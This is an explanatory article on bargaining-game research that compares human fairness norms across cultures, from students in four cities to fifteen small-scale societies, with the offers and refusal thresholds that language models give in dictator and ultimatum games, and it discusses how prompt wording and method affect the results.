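# Whose fairness norms do language model negotiators carry into bargaining?

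## How do bargaining games measure a fairness norm?

Bargaining games are experiments in which two people divide a sum of money under fixed rules. Economists and anthropologists use them to study fairness norms, which are a population's shared expectations about which divisions are decent and which a person may turn down. The players are usually strangers who meet once and take home real money, so a generous offer or an angry refusal costs them money. People in different societies play these games differently.

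Large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now play the same games, and people and firms have begun to let them negotiate. The person or firm a model negotiates for is its principal. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) frames the economic question about such models as "whose preferences they impose". A model's offers and refusals might follow the habits of one human population, of a mixture, or of no particular population. Finding out which requires a measure that works for both people and models.

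### Two games with a pie of 100

In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one player, the dictator, a fixed sum called the pie, such as $100. The dictator decides how much to pass to a second player, who has no say. If she passes $20, she keeps $80 and the game ends. A player who cares only about her own money passes nothing. Fear of retaliation cannot explain a gift, because the second player has no way to retaliate.

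The ultimatum game adds one move. A proposer suggests how to divide the 100, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder accepts an offer of 20, the proposer keeps 80. If the responder refuses, both get nothing.

If both players cared only about money, the responder would accept an offer of 20, because refusing would leave her with nothing. She would accept 1 for the same reason. The proposer, foreseeing this, would offer 1 or even 0, since the responder loses nothing by accepting 0. Real proposers usually offer far more, and real responders often refuse small shares.

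A proposer in the ultimatum game may offer 45 because she wants the other player to have the money, or because she expects a lower offer to be refused. In the dictator game the other player cannot refuse, so only the first motive remains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people from one population give 25 on average as dictators and offer 45 as proposers. Then about 25 of the 45 looks like generosity and the other 20 like fear of refusal. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) ran this comparison in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*. When real money was at stake, offers differed significantly between the two games, so fairness alone could not explain what proposers offered. The result was the same when the amount of money was doubled.

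The subtraction is rough because it assumes that people feel equally generous towards someone who can veto the offer and someone who can't. It is still informative at the extremes. If a player gives 50 in both games, the difference is zero, and there is no evidence that she was thinking about refusal when she made her ultimatum offer.

### Finding the point of refusal

Refusals are in some ways the better evidence, since a responder who turns down 20 gives up 20. Experimenters measure her rejection threshold, the smallest share she will accept, in three ways.

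The simplest way to measure a responder's threshold, the lowest offer she will accept, is to show her one actual offer and record her answer. This is close to real bargaining, but it yields little information. A responder who accepts 40 has revealed only that her threshold is no higher than 40, and if hardly anyone offers 10, researchers learn little about how responders would answer it. The strategy method, which goes back to work by Reinhard Selten in 1967, avoids this problem. The responder accepts or rejects every possible offer before she learns the real one, and her answer to the real one is binding. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) describes an experiment with 66 pairs in which only five first movers passed the decision on to their partner. The strategy method produced 66 observations, where waiting for actual decisions would have produced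 five.

A third way is to ask responders for the minimum offer they would accept. This is quick, but it assumes that someone who accepts 30 also accepts everything above 30. Chen and Schonger (2025), in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, point out that people who answer for every offer sometimes switch between refusing and accepting more than once. A responder might refuse 10, accept 40 and refuse 80. A stated minimum cannot record the refusal of 80, so this method misses refusals of hyper-fair offers, which give the responder more than half of the pie.

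Studies still disagree on whether the strategy method and the direct-response method give the same results. Brandts and Charness surveyed 29 comparisons across many kinds of game and found no difference in 16, a difference in four and mixed results in nine. Punishment tended to be lower under the strategy method. Chen and Schonger found the reverse for the ultimatum game: responders who faced one actual offer accepted about 20 percentage points more often, both in pooled data from earlier experiments and in their own online experiment with 78 responders and a pie of 50 cents. *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026), with over 8,000 participants, reports that the strategy method left refusals of unfair offers unchanged and reduced refusals of fair ones, which it interprets as fewer mistakes. This study deserves the most weight because of its sample size, but its simplified ultimatum game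 allowed only binary choices, so it cannot show the lowest offer a responder would accept. Comparisons with models should match stated minimums with stated minimums and yes-or-no answers with yes-or-no answers, because otherwise a difference in method could be mistaken for a difference in norms.

### A formula for disliking inequality

The economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), proposed a formula that turns a threshold into a measure of preference. In the two-player case, a player's satisfaction U with an outcome is

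U = own − α × max(other − own, 0) − β × max(own − other, 0)

Here "own" and "other" are the two players' payoffs, α (alpha) measures how much a player minds being behind, and β (beta) measures how much she minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is never larger than α. They also assume that β is at least 0 and below 1, because a player with β equal to 1 would throw away a dollar to shrink her lead by a dollar, which they find very implausible.

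The threshold follows in a few lines. Set the pie to 1 and let the proposer offer a share s below one half. The responder would get s and the proposer 1 − s, so she would be behind by 1 − 2s. Accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s) to her. Refusing leaves both with nothing, which is worth 0. She accepts if

s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, that is, if s ≥ α / (1 + 2α)

The threshold is 25% of the pie when α is 0.5 and 33% when α is 1. If the pie is 100 and a responder with α at 1 is offered 30, she gets 40 less than the proposer. She refuses because 30 − 40 is negative. If she is offered 35, she gets 30 less than the proposer and accepts because 35 − 30 is positive. The threshold stays below 50% however large α is.

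To match the ultimatum experiments of the time, Fehr and Schmidt assumed the mixture of responders in the first three columns below. The last column adds what a proposer would earn on average from a pie of 100 by offering each threshold to a random responder.

| α | Smallest share accepted | Assumed proportion of responders | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30% | 30 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 30% | 45 |
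| 1 | 33% | 30% | 60 |
| 4 | 44% | 10% | 56 |

An offer of 33 earns a proposer the most on average, given how often these responders refuse each offer, which makes it the income-maximising offer for this population. A completely selfish proposer who knows these refusal rates would give away a third of the pie, so a fair-looking offer is little evidence that the proposer cares about fairness unless we also know which offers the responders would have refused.

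The formula never predicts that a responder will refuse more than half. If her share s is larger than one half, she is ahead by 2s − 1, and accepting is worth s − β(2s − 1). Because β is below 1, this is always more than s − (2s − 1), which equals 1 − s and so is at least 0, the value of refusing. A responder offered 80 out of 100 may dislike being 60 ahead, but she could make the outcome equal only by giving up the whole 80. Anthropologists have nonetheless recorded refusals of these "hyper-fair" offers in some small-scale societies (communities of foragers, herders or small farmers), which no permitted values of α and β can reproduce.

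The formula also predicts behavior in the dictator game poorly. Each dollar passed costs the dictator one dollar and narrows her lead by two, so passing money benefits her only if β is above 0.5. She should pass either half or nothing, yet many real dictators choose something in between. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge this and suggest fixing it by making the dislike of being ahead nonlinear.

The formula has a more serious limitation for comparing cultures, because it assumes that everyone's reference point is the equal split and that people differ only in how strongly they react to departures from it. Fehr and Schmidt defend this assumption for laboratory experiments, where strangers arrive as equals and draw their roles at random. In a society where people think a proposer is entitled to more, or where a large gift creates a debt, the reference point may differ. The motive for refusing an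 offer is also uncertain, since a rival theory by the economist Matthew Rabin explains refusals as punishment of unkind intentions. An α estimated from someone's refusals is therefore best read as a summary of her choices.

Researchers can also ask people about norms directly. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) measured norms for each possible amount in games where a model acts for a person. Approval of dictators' gifts rose as the gifts increased to five units, but was lower at six and seven. What people approve of in such ratings may differ from what they will pay for in the games.

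### How a language model plays

A model plays by answering a text prompt. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) describe the ultimatum game in a few plain sentences and ask the model how much to propose. The answer must follow a fixed format, with one amount to keep and one to distribute. When the model is the responder, they ask for the lowest share it would accept, as a number between 0 and 1. They repeat each prompt 50 times, starting afresh each time so that answers can't influence each other, and discard answers that are incomplete or do not add up.

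Studies of language models also differ in how they find a responder's threshold. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) asks the responder for the minimum offer it would accept from a pie of $100. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) gives the responder one actual offer out of 100 tokens to accept or reject.

Repeating a prompt doesn't measure variety within a population the way recruiting more people does. Models produce text by sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is, so answers can vary from run to run, though often they barely do. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, ran four models through dictator, ultimatum and other games. Across these games, the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded, had about a quarter of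 the spread of human answers, while those of a small Llama model from Meta were nearly as spread out as people's. A hundred identical answers show only that one model is consistent, and a model can match the human average even if its answers are distributed differently from people's.

Another difference is that models receive no money, even when a prompt describes the tokens as having real monetary value, as the one in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* does. Payment can matter among people. Forsythe and colleagues could replicate their ultimatum result with paid players but not with unpaid ones. Wang and colleagues conjecture that removing the hypothetical payments from a prompt would change little for models. They may well be right, but that wouldn't settle whether models should be compared with paid or unpaid people.

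A larger worry is that a game's wording can change the result. In *Benevolent Dictators*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator game and ran each ten times on eight models, all of them now old. They also varied the currency, the amount and the system prompt (the standing instruction a model receives before the user's message). DeepSeek's and Anthropic's models stayed close to an even split throughout, but Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was far more generous when the amount was in "BTC" than when it was in "Bitcoin". The answer format also matters. When Wang and colleagues replaced an open number with a menu of 21 options, the average decision changed significantly in 11 of 20 comparisons.

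Some results are more stable. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) had another model rewrite its ultimatum prompts, and GPT-4o's behaviour hardly changed, though the check covered only games with a greedy proposer. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) suggests sorting such tests by whether they change the information the model is given or only how it is presented, such as the order in which two actions are listed. Nothing in the game justifies a shift in behaviour when only the presentation changes, so a choice that depends on the order of two options hardly reflects a norm. Since stability differs so much between models, a result from a single prompt is weak evidence until someone has reworded the prompt and got the same result.

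### Three things "carrying a norm" can mean

Saying that a model carries a culture's fairness norm can mean that its default offers match that culture's average offer. Default offers are the ones a model makes when the prompt states the game and names no culture, personality or goal. For example, a model might offer 45 by default in a game where people in some country offer 45 on average. Such a match is easy to test for but doesn't establish much, because many populations can share an average, and they can arrive at it through generosity or fear of refusal.

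A stronger claim is that the whole pattern matches: dictator gifts, ultimatum offers, thresholds, the treatment of hyper-fair offers, and the spread of answers around each average. Testing it takes many games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models and 38 games, which shows that testing at this scale is feasible. Two games can be enough to reveal a mismatch. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o consistently gave away $50 of $100 as dictator and set its minimum at $1 every time as responder. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, giving half requires a β of at least 0.5, and α may not be smaller than β, so the threshold should be at least 25%. A threshold of 1% implies an α of about 0.01. No single person who fits the formula would make both choices. Comparing dictator gifts alone would therefore have suggested that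 the model has a human-looking taste for equality, which its $1 minimum contradicts.

The claim can also mean that the model persists in a population's pattern when told to act otherwise. Researchers usually test this with a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a farmer from a named country. This may be the most important sense for a principal, since a default is easy to correct if one sentence of instruction can change it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, personas significantly changed about 36% of decisions overall and 52% of those in the responder's role. When a persona doesn't change a model's decisions, the model may be keeping to its usual norm, or it may have learned too little about how such a person bargains to imitate one. An instruction that needs no cultural knowledge, such as "refuse anything below 40", helps distinguish these explanations.

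## How much do human societies differ in what they offer and refuse?

University students play the ultimatum game in much the same way wherever economists have tested them. Proposers offer 40 to 45% of the money on average, the most common offer is half, and responders refuse an offer of 20% about half the time. In the dictator game, the average gift is usually 20 to 30%, and the most common choice is to give nothing. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues give these figures as the student norm in *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective* (2005) and compare them with results from fifteen societies where people play quite differently.

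### Students in four cities

Even students differ somewhat from country to country. In *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo* (Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues, 1991), students played ten rounds of the ultimatum game, with a new partner each round. By the last round, the most common offer was 50% in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana and 40% in Tokyo and Jerusalem. Responders in Tokyo and Jerusalem were also less likely to refuse a low offer. So proposers and responders in each city seem to have had similar ideas of how low a decent offer could be.

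The differences in bargaining between cities could have come from how the experiment was run, since the players in each city read instructions in their own language, earned their own currency and mostly faced a different experimenter. To check this, Roth and colleagues also ran a market game in which several buyers bid against each other to trade with a single seller. In theory, competition should give the seller nearly all the gains, and this happened in all four cities, with no differences that affected earnings. A bad translation or an intimidating experimenter should have affected the market game too.

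This control is good but imperfect. Competition leaves a buyer very little choice, so the market game may be insensitive to things that would easily shift an offer between two people. Botelho, Harrison and colleagues (2001) reanalysed the bargaining data in *Bargaining Behavior, Demographics and Nationality* and found an experimenter effect. Offers were about 4.6 percentage points higher in sessions run by Shmuel Zamir, who ran all the Israeli sessions and one American one. Adjusting for this made the country difference larger, with first-round offers in Israel 9.5 points below those in the United States. The adjustment depends heavily on Zamir's single American session, so its exact size is doubtful.

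The reanalysis still supports the main conclusion of Roth and colleagues. It also shows that the countries diverged as players gained experience, with offers rising slowly in the United States and falling in Israel and Japan. In the first round, Israeli responders were about 20 percentage points more likely than American ones to accept the same offer.

### Fifteen small-scale societies

In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich found a much larger difference when he ran the ultimatum game with the Machiguenga, who farm forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon. They offered 26% on average and hardly ever refused an offer. When he repeated the procedure with graduate students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), the average offer was 48%.

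Twelve field researchers then took the game to fifteen small-scale societies in twelve countries. Each of 564 pairs played once, anonymously, to divide a sum worth at least a day's local wages. In most places the researchers first tested people's understanding of the rules and left out those who struggled. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, gave a short first account of the results. The table below uses the fuller 2005 figures for eight of the groups.

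| Group | Pairs | Mean offer | Most common offer | Offers refused | Offers of 20% or less refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera (whale hunters, Indonesia) | 19 | 57% | 50% | 20% (4 of 20) | 3 of 8 |
| Ache (foragers and farmers, Paraguay) | 51 | 48% | 50% and 40% | 0% (0 of 51) | 0 of 2 |
| Orma (herders, Kenya) | 56 | 44% | 50% | 4% (2 of 56) | no such offers |
| Au (foragers and farmers, Papua New Guinea) | 30 | 43% | 30% | 27% (8 of 30) | 1 of 1 |
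| Gnau (foragers and farmers, Papua New Guinea) | 25 | 38% | 40% | 40% (10 of 25) | 3 of 6 |
| Tsimane (forest farmers, Bolivia) | 70 | 37% | 50% and 30% | 0% (0 of 70) | 0 of 5 |
| Hadza (foragers, Tanzania) | 55 | 33% | 20% and 50% | 24% (13 of 55) | 9 of 21 |
| Machiguenga (forest farmers, Peru) | 21 | 26% | 15% and 25% | 5% (1 of 21) | 1 of 10 |

The Lamalera responders were answering offers that the experimenter had made up, because real proposers there offered so much. The most common offers listed for the Ache come from the 2001 account. The 2005 table lists only 40%, made by 22% of proposers, which is inconsistent with the same paper's statement that 79% offered either 40% or half.

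Average offers range from about a quarter of the sum to well over half, while those in industrialised societies usually fall between 40 and 50%. Nearly half of the Tsimane offers were at or below 30%, and responders accepted all of them. More than three quarters of Machiguenga offers were below 30%, and responders refused only one of those. In about half of the societies, responders behaved roughly as if they cared only about money, whereas students generally do not behave this way. Someone who had seen only the student data could have concluded that people everywhere want to punish low offers.

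The Hadza punished stinginess, refusing 43% of the offers at or below 20%. The Au and the Gnau refused offers above half about as often as offers below half. The Fehr-Schmidt formula cannot reproduce these refusals of hyper-fair offers. Henrich and colleagues connect the refusals with gift-giving in New Guinea, where accepting a large gift, even an unsolicited one, makes the receiver subordinate and obliges her to repay when and how the giver chooses. A responder with that experience might well see an offer of 70% as an unwanted obligation.

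Some of these rates are based on very few cases. For example, only one Au proposer offered 20% or less. The 2001 paper reports two refusals among the Quichua and none among the Achuar, a neighbouring group in Ecuador, while the 2005 paper reports the reverse. The broad contrasts, such as 70 Tsimane acceptances against 13 Hadza refusals, don't depend on discrepancies this small.

Procedures also varied. Some fieldworkers explained the game to a group and others to one person at a time. In Lamalera the players divided cigarettes, worth about ten days' wages, so that the game would not look like gambling. Botelho and colleagues consider this variation a serious weakness, and add that the project declined to give them its raw data. Henrich and colleagues answer that large differences remain where the same researcher used the same procedure. Henrich got average offers of 26% from the Machiguenga,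 34% from Mapuche farmers in Chile and 48% from the UCLA students. John Patton, another member of the team, got 43% from the Achuar and 25% from the Quichua. This reply is convincing for these groups, but less so for Lamalera, where the goods, the stakes and the researcher were all different.

### Generosity or fear of refusal

Three of the societies also played the dictator game, so the rough subtraction of dictator gifts from ultimatum offers is possible for them.

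| Group | Mean dictator gift | Mean ultimatum offer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsimane | 32% | 37% | 5 points |
| Orma | 31% | 44% | 13 points |
| Hadza | 20% | 33% | 13 points |

Tsimane proposers gave almost as much when responders could not refuse as when they could, which makes sense because Tsimane responders never refused. Hadza proposers gave much less when responders could not refuse. The Orma are harder to explain. Their proposers offered 13 points more when responders could refuse, although responders refused only two of 56 offers. The proposers may have been guarding against that small risk.

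Henrich and colleagues examined this possibility by using each group's refusals to estimate its income-maximising offer. The average offer was higher than this estimate in every group for which they could make one, although the two were close among the Hadza and the Sangu farmers of Tanzania. They could not make an estimate for groups without refusals, or for the Au and the Gnau, whose responders were no more likely to accept larger offers than smaller ones.

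Ordinary dislike of risk does not explain the excess well. If it explained the offers of the Shona, farmers in Zimbabwe, they would have to dislike risk so much that they would trade a 50% chance of $9 for a certain four cents. The researchers also measured attitudes to risk directly among the Mapuche and the Sangu, and found that both groups liked gambles.

Proposers' uncertainty about what responders would refuse explains the offers better. The researchers resampled the refusals a thousand times and recalculated the income-maximising offer each time, which gave a range of beliefs a proposer might reasonably hold. In six groups, the average offer was just above the most pessimistic estimate. The Machiguenga offered 26% on average, compared with a most pessimistic estimate of 25%, and the Orma offered 43%, compared with 40%. People in these groups offered about what a selfish proposer who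 was very worried about refusal would have offered.

### Markets, cooperation and everyday life

Henrich and colleagues proposed two reasons why the Machiguenga offer 26% and the Lamalera 57%. The first is "payoffs to cooperation", or how much people's livelihood depends on working with others outside the immediate family. A Machiguenga family can support itself almost alone, while a Lamalera whaling boat needs a crew of a dozen or more, who must then agree on how to share the whale. The second is market integration, or how much people rely on buying and selling in daily life. Someone who often trades with strangers has practice dealing fairly with them.

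To measure the two, the fieldworkers stood in a line and compared their society with those of their neighbours, swapping places until nobody needed to move. The 2005 analysis averaged the ranking for market integration with those for settlement size and political complexity, because the three rose and fell together. It then fitted this equation to the groups' average offers:

average offer = 0.261 + 0.021 × (rank for payoffs to cooperation) + 0.012 × (combined market rank)

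The equation predicts that the Lamalera, ranked 7 and 9, will offer 0.261 + 0.147 + 0.108, or about 52% of the pie. They offered 57%. It predicts about 34% for the Machiguenga, ranked 1 and 4.5, who offered 26%. The equation orders the two groups correctly but understates the gap between them. Overall, the two rankings account for 47% of the variance in the societies' average offers.

This is a strong correlation for such crude measures, but the evidence that markets cause higher offers is weaker than it looks. Henrich and colleagues say that the rankings are subjective and that they cannot tell which way the causation runs. If markets teach people to share with strangers, those who trade or work for wages should offer more than neighbours who do neither. That was true of the Orma, but in six other groups wage labour was not significantly related to offers. Tsimane living near the market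 town of San Borja offered no more than those in remote villages.

The researchers also suggest that players looked for a familiar situation that resembled the game and acted as they would there. Ache hunters leave their kill outside the camp for others to find and share out, and Ache proposers made high offers even though nobody refused any. Hadza hunters sometimes wait until dark to sneak meat into their shelters, and they share largely because they fear gossip and ostracism. In the game, the Hadza made low offers and often refused them, which is consistent with how they share meat.

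The researchers drew these parallels after seeing the results, which makes them weaker evidence. Kim Hill, who ran the Ache games, had also explained the rules by comparing them with the way the Ache divide the fat of game animals, which probably encouraged the players to treat the pie like meat. The Orma offer better evidence. In a public goods game, where each player decides how much to put into a common pot, they contributed 58% on average and named the game after the *harambee*, their village collection for schools and roads. The researchers report no prompting for the name.

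### Seventy-five experiments together

*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) is a meta-analysis of 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries, all from games played for real money. On average, proposers offered 40% of the money and responders refused 16% of offers. Average offers varied less across results than refusal rates did, with standard deviations of about 6 and 11 percentage points respectively.

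When the countries were grouped into regions, offers did not differ significantly, but refusals did. Compared with responders in the eastern United States who received the same size of offer, responders in Asia refused about 13 percentage points more often, and those in the western United States refused 7 points less often.

The Asian result deserves little weight. It is significant only at the 10% level, and "Asia" combines Japan and Indonesia with Mongolia and Papua New Guinea. The refusal rate was 5% in the Mongolian results and about 34% in those from Papua New Guinea, so a single regional figure is a poor summary. The gap within the United States, between its two sides, has stronger statistical support. Method mattered as much as geography. Studies that asked responders to state a minimum in advance had refusal rates about 13 points higher than studies that showed them an actual offer.

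Oosterbeek and colleagues also tried to explain the differences with national scores for individualism, acceptance of unequal power, respect for authority, trust and approval of competition, as well as income and inequality. They tested each of these seven measures against both offers and refusals. Only one of the fourteen results was significant at the 5% level: proposers offered less in countries with more respect for authority. Chance alone would produce about one such result in fourteen tests, and the authority scores covered only 13 of the 25 countries. The meta-analysis gives little reason to think that standard cultural scores can predict how people in a country bargain.

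Researchers can separate people's view of a fair division from self-interest and fear of refusal by asking them to divide money between two strangers. A project called Fairness Around the World does this with pairs of online workers. Lange, Miniesy and colleagues (2023) report in *Sharing norms and negotiations across cultures* that Egyptians were among the people who most often chose equality in this project, while Germans were much less inclined to do so. In related work, Almås and colleagues (2020) found that Americans and Norwegians hold largely different views of which inequalities are fair, so rich Western countries evidently don't share one fairness norm either.

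### When the players come from different cultures

Most of these experiments pair people with others from the same place. Someone negotiating with foreigners also has to guess what the other side considers fair, and may treat them differently from people at home.

The Achuar and the Quichua live together and intermarry in Conambo, in the Ecuadorian Amazon. Patton paired them at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same mixture of responders and the same chance of refusal for any given offer. Achuar proposers offered 43% of the stake and Quichua proposers 25%. The two groups must have differed in generosity or in which offers they expected responders to refuse.

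Lange and colleagues recruited 592 students in Hamburg and Cairo, half of them women, and told each one their partner's gender and whether the partner was German or Egyptian. All the students divided 100 tokens as a dictator and as a proposer. As responders, they said whether they would accept each possible offer, in steps of ten.

The German students offered more in the ultimatum game than they gave as dictators. The Egyptian students did not, so their offers show no sign of an extra amount added to avoid refusal. Egyptian women even offered Egyptian men less when the men could refuse. This makes sense given that a substantial fraction of Egyptian responders refused very favourable offers, particularly from other Egyptians. Refusals of hyper-fair offers are therefore not confined to the Au and the Gnau of New Guinea, though the motives may differ between places. Lange and colleagues attribute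 the Egyptian refusals to a strong norm of equality, whereas Henrich and colleagues suggest that the Au and the Gnau refused for fear of debt.

Players also misjudged each other. Germans expected Egyptian men to be far less generous than they were, and Egyptian men expected more generosity from Germans than they got. German women gave Egyptian men significantly less than they gave other partners, while the Egyptian students treated all partners much alike. Lange and colleagues cite a similar finding by Goerg and colleagues (2016), who ran an investment game between Germans, Israelis and Palestinians and found that people's beliefs about the other side were often badly wrong.

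The study compares one university in each country, and the Cairo students attended a private one. Each combination of player and partner had only 37 people. All participants played the dictator games first, which may have made them more consistent from game to game. The results are best read as evidence about these students, though they also suggest that knowing both sides' norms at home may not be enough to predict how they will deal with each other.

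### Is a country the right unit?

Most of the country comparisons above have the weakness of using a single city to represent each country. Oosterbeek and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether Pittsburgh differs more from Jerusalem than from New York. This matters for comparisons of the United States and Japan, which have produced conflicting results. Roth and colleagues found higher offers in the United States, while Buchan and colleagues (1999), with students in Pennsylvania and Tokyo, found higher offers in Japan.

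Botelho and colleagues extend the objection, noting that an apparent country difference could come from who took part, for instance if one sample had more women. Roth and colleagues had not recorded their players' sex or age, so Botelho and colleagues ran new ultimatum games with 60 students in Moscow and 60 in South Carolina, using the same experimenter throughout and collecting detailed personal information.

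Whether Russian and American offers differed depended on how the data were analysed. The first analysis, which ignored changes over the five rounds, found no significant country effect. A later analysis that allowed for a trend found that Russian opening offers were 7.6 percentage points below American ones, and that American offers rose by 0.6 points a round.

The results also differed by sex. Russian women made higher opening offers than any other group, while Russian men made lower ones than American men, so an average "Russian" offer would describe neither. As responders, Russian men were 38 percentage points more likely to accept than Russian women. Each country had only about 30 proposers and 30 responders, which makes these subgroups small. The pattern among Russian women needs repeating before anyone relies on it, although the criticism of country averages doesn't depend on that pattern.

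Large differences remain between some small-scale societies and students, and among those societies themselves. The gap of 22 points between the Machiguenga and the UCLA students is far larger than any effect Botelho and colleagues found by changing the analysis. Sex, age, schooling and wealth did not predict offers in the fifteen-society data once Henrich and colleagues allowed for group membership. Differences between students in industrialised countries are smaller, and their size and even direction can change with the sample. The finding that some populations refuse hyper-fair offers also looks solid, because studies have found it in very different places and with different ways of asking.

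The groups that differ in their offers are often smaller than a nation or a people with its own language. Hadza in the largest camp offered 40% on average and those in smaller camps 27%, although families move freely between camps. Among the Tsimane, the best predictor of an offer was the village. But the Torguud and the Kazakhs of Mongolia offered 35% and 36% despite deep cultural and historical differences, and the Au and the Gnau share their unusual refusals although they don't understand each other's languages.

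Most of the variation in offers is between individuals in the same group. In the fifteen-society data, group membership accounts for about 12% of the variance in individual offers. Market integration and payoffs to cooperation explain roughly half of the variation between group averages, so they explain perhaps 6% of the variation between individual offers. A group's average can also describe few of its members. The Hadza mean was 33%, but their most common offers were 20% and 50%.

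## How much do models offer when no culture is named?

Default offers in the ultimatum game range from under 10% of the money to more than two thirds, depending on the model. Average offers in the fifteen small-scale societies varied less, from about 25% to 57%. A single model's offers can also span most of this range when a researcher changes the stake, the opponent or a few words of the prompt.

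Early studies from 2023 and 2024, mostly of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, generally found that chatbots divided money like typical people or more fairly, as Ma (2024) recounts in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* Ma's own dictator games cast doubt on this, because how close a model came to human giving depended on the model's family and the prompt, in no clear pattern.

### Six models and four prompts

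Araujo and Uhlig ran the ultimatum game with stakes of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. In two of their four prompts, the model has money to divide between itself and another player, who is either a person or another AI. In the other two, a user asks for advice on how much to offer a person or an AI. No prompt names a country or a personality.

The table shows each model's average offer over all prompts and stakes, followed by its offers from a $10 pie. Most of the model names include the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

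| Model | Average offer | For itself, to an AI | For itself, to a person | Advising, to an AI | Advising, to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (OpenAI) | 7.5% | 9% | 17% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 23.2% | 50% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 33.1% | 54% | 50% | 10% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 44.1% | 92% | 100% | 7% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 57% | 78% | 70% | 70% |
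| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | 67.9% | 68% | 81% | 100% | 85% |

The last four columns come from adding the coefficients of Araujo and Uhlig's most detailed regression. The regression is linear, so these figures are approximate, and estimates below 0% or above 100% appear as 0% or 100%.

The overall averages are a poor summary of some models' offers. Llama 3.3 70B averages 44%, close to the usual human offer, but none of its four offers from $10 is near that. The DeepSeek model offers about half in three of the four situations and 10% in the other. Only GPT-5 mini makes consistently low offers. For a given prompt and stake, most of the models give nearly the same answer every time, with Mistral the main exception.

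Four of the six models offered more to people than to AIs. The difference was 27 percentage points for DeepSeek, 13 for the small Llama and about 7 for GPT-5 mini and Mistral. Gemma offered people 24 points less, and the large Llama showed no significant difference overall.

Each tenfold increase in the pie lowered the offer by about 5 points for DeepSeek and Mistral, 9 for the large Llama and 13 for the small one, although the stake should not matter to a player who cares only about money. GPT-5 mini's offers hardly changed. Gemma's rose by about 6 points, mostly because of its advice to people facing an AI. The regression estimates that Gemma would advise them to offer almost nothing out of $10 and about 86% out of $10,000, which is hard to explain by any fairness norm.

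All six models are now old. Five are open models from 2023 to early 2025 that Araujo and Uhlig could run on a notebook computer, and the sixth, GPT-5 mini, came out in August 2025. The results show how much default offers can vary but are a poor guide to what a current model would offer.

### Acting and advising

The two offers that stand out most are those of Llama 3.3 70B, which are about 92% when it plays for itself and about 20% when it advises a person. They come from a simpler regression than the one behind the table:

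offer = 91.6 − 6.0 × (number of tenfold increases above $10) − 71.6 (if advising) − 1.8 (if the responder is a person)

With a $10 pie and an AI responder, the model offers 91.6% of the pie when playing for itself. When it advises a person, the equation gives an offer 71.6 percentage points lower, or 20%.

The 20% is misleading because this equation assumes that a larger pie has the same effect in all four situations. The detailed regression, which drops that assumption, estimates that the model advises offering 7% of a $10 pie to an AI and 1% to a person. For a $10,000 pie, the estimates are about zero to an AI and 34% to a person. So the model advises someone facing a person to offer a larger share when more money is at stake. Averaged over all stakes and both kinds of opponent, the published figures imply offers of about 83% when the model plays for itself and 10% when it advises.

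The gap is therefore real, and even larger than the difference between the usual pair of numbers, but its cause is less clear. Both advising prompts begin with "I need your help with an economic problem", which the other two prompts lack. A model might respond to that phrase with the textbook solution of offering as little as possible, whoever the money belongs to. Araujo and Uhlig did not vary the phrase separately. Adding it to the prompts in which the model plays for itself could settle the matter.

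The models also had to give a reason for each offer. In many of them, refusal is the main danger and a generous offer is the safe choice. Mistral, for example, advised a person to keep $1 and give an AI $9 to maximize the chance of acceptance. GPT-5 mini, by contrast, recommended offering 1% because a rational responder would accept anything above zero. Some reasons contain plain mistakes, such as calling the game zero-sum. Araujo and Uhlig warn that a stated reason may not be what produced the offer, so Mistral's explanation is weak evidence that its generosity comes from anything like fear of refusal.

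### Earnings the models gave up

Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how much each proposer could have earned. They assumed a person accepts offers of 25% or more and refuses anything less. For an AI responder, they used the average minimum acceptable offer in the same model's answers as responder.

From a pie of 100, a proposer facing a person could then keep at most 75. An offer of 50 leaves the proposer with 50, which is 33% less than that maximum. An offer of 92 leaves 8, which is 89% less. An offer of 7 is rejected, so the proposer gets nothing. Very generous and very stingy proposers can therefore do about equally badly.

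When playing for itself, the large Llama lost about 96% of the possible earnings because it gave nearly everything away. When it advised people facing other people, it lost 83%, largely because many of its offers were too low. The DeepSeek model lost 100% when advising people who faced an AI. It recommended offering about 10%, but its average demand as an AI responder facing a person was higher, so the calculation counts all its offers as refused.

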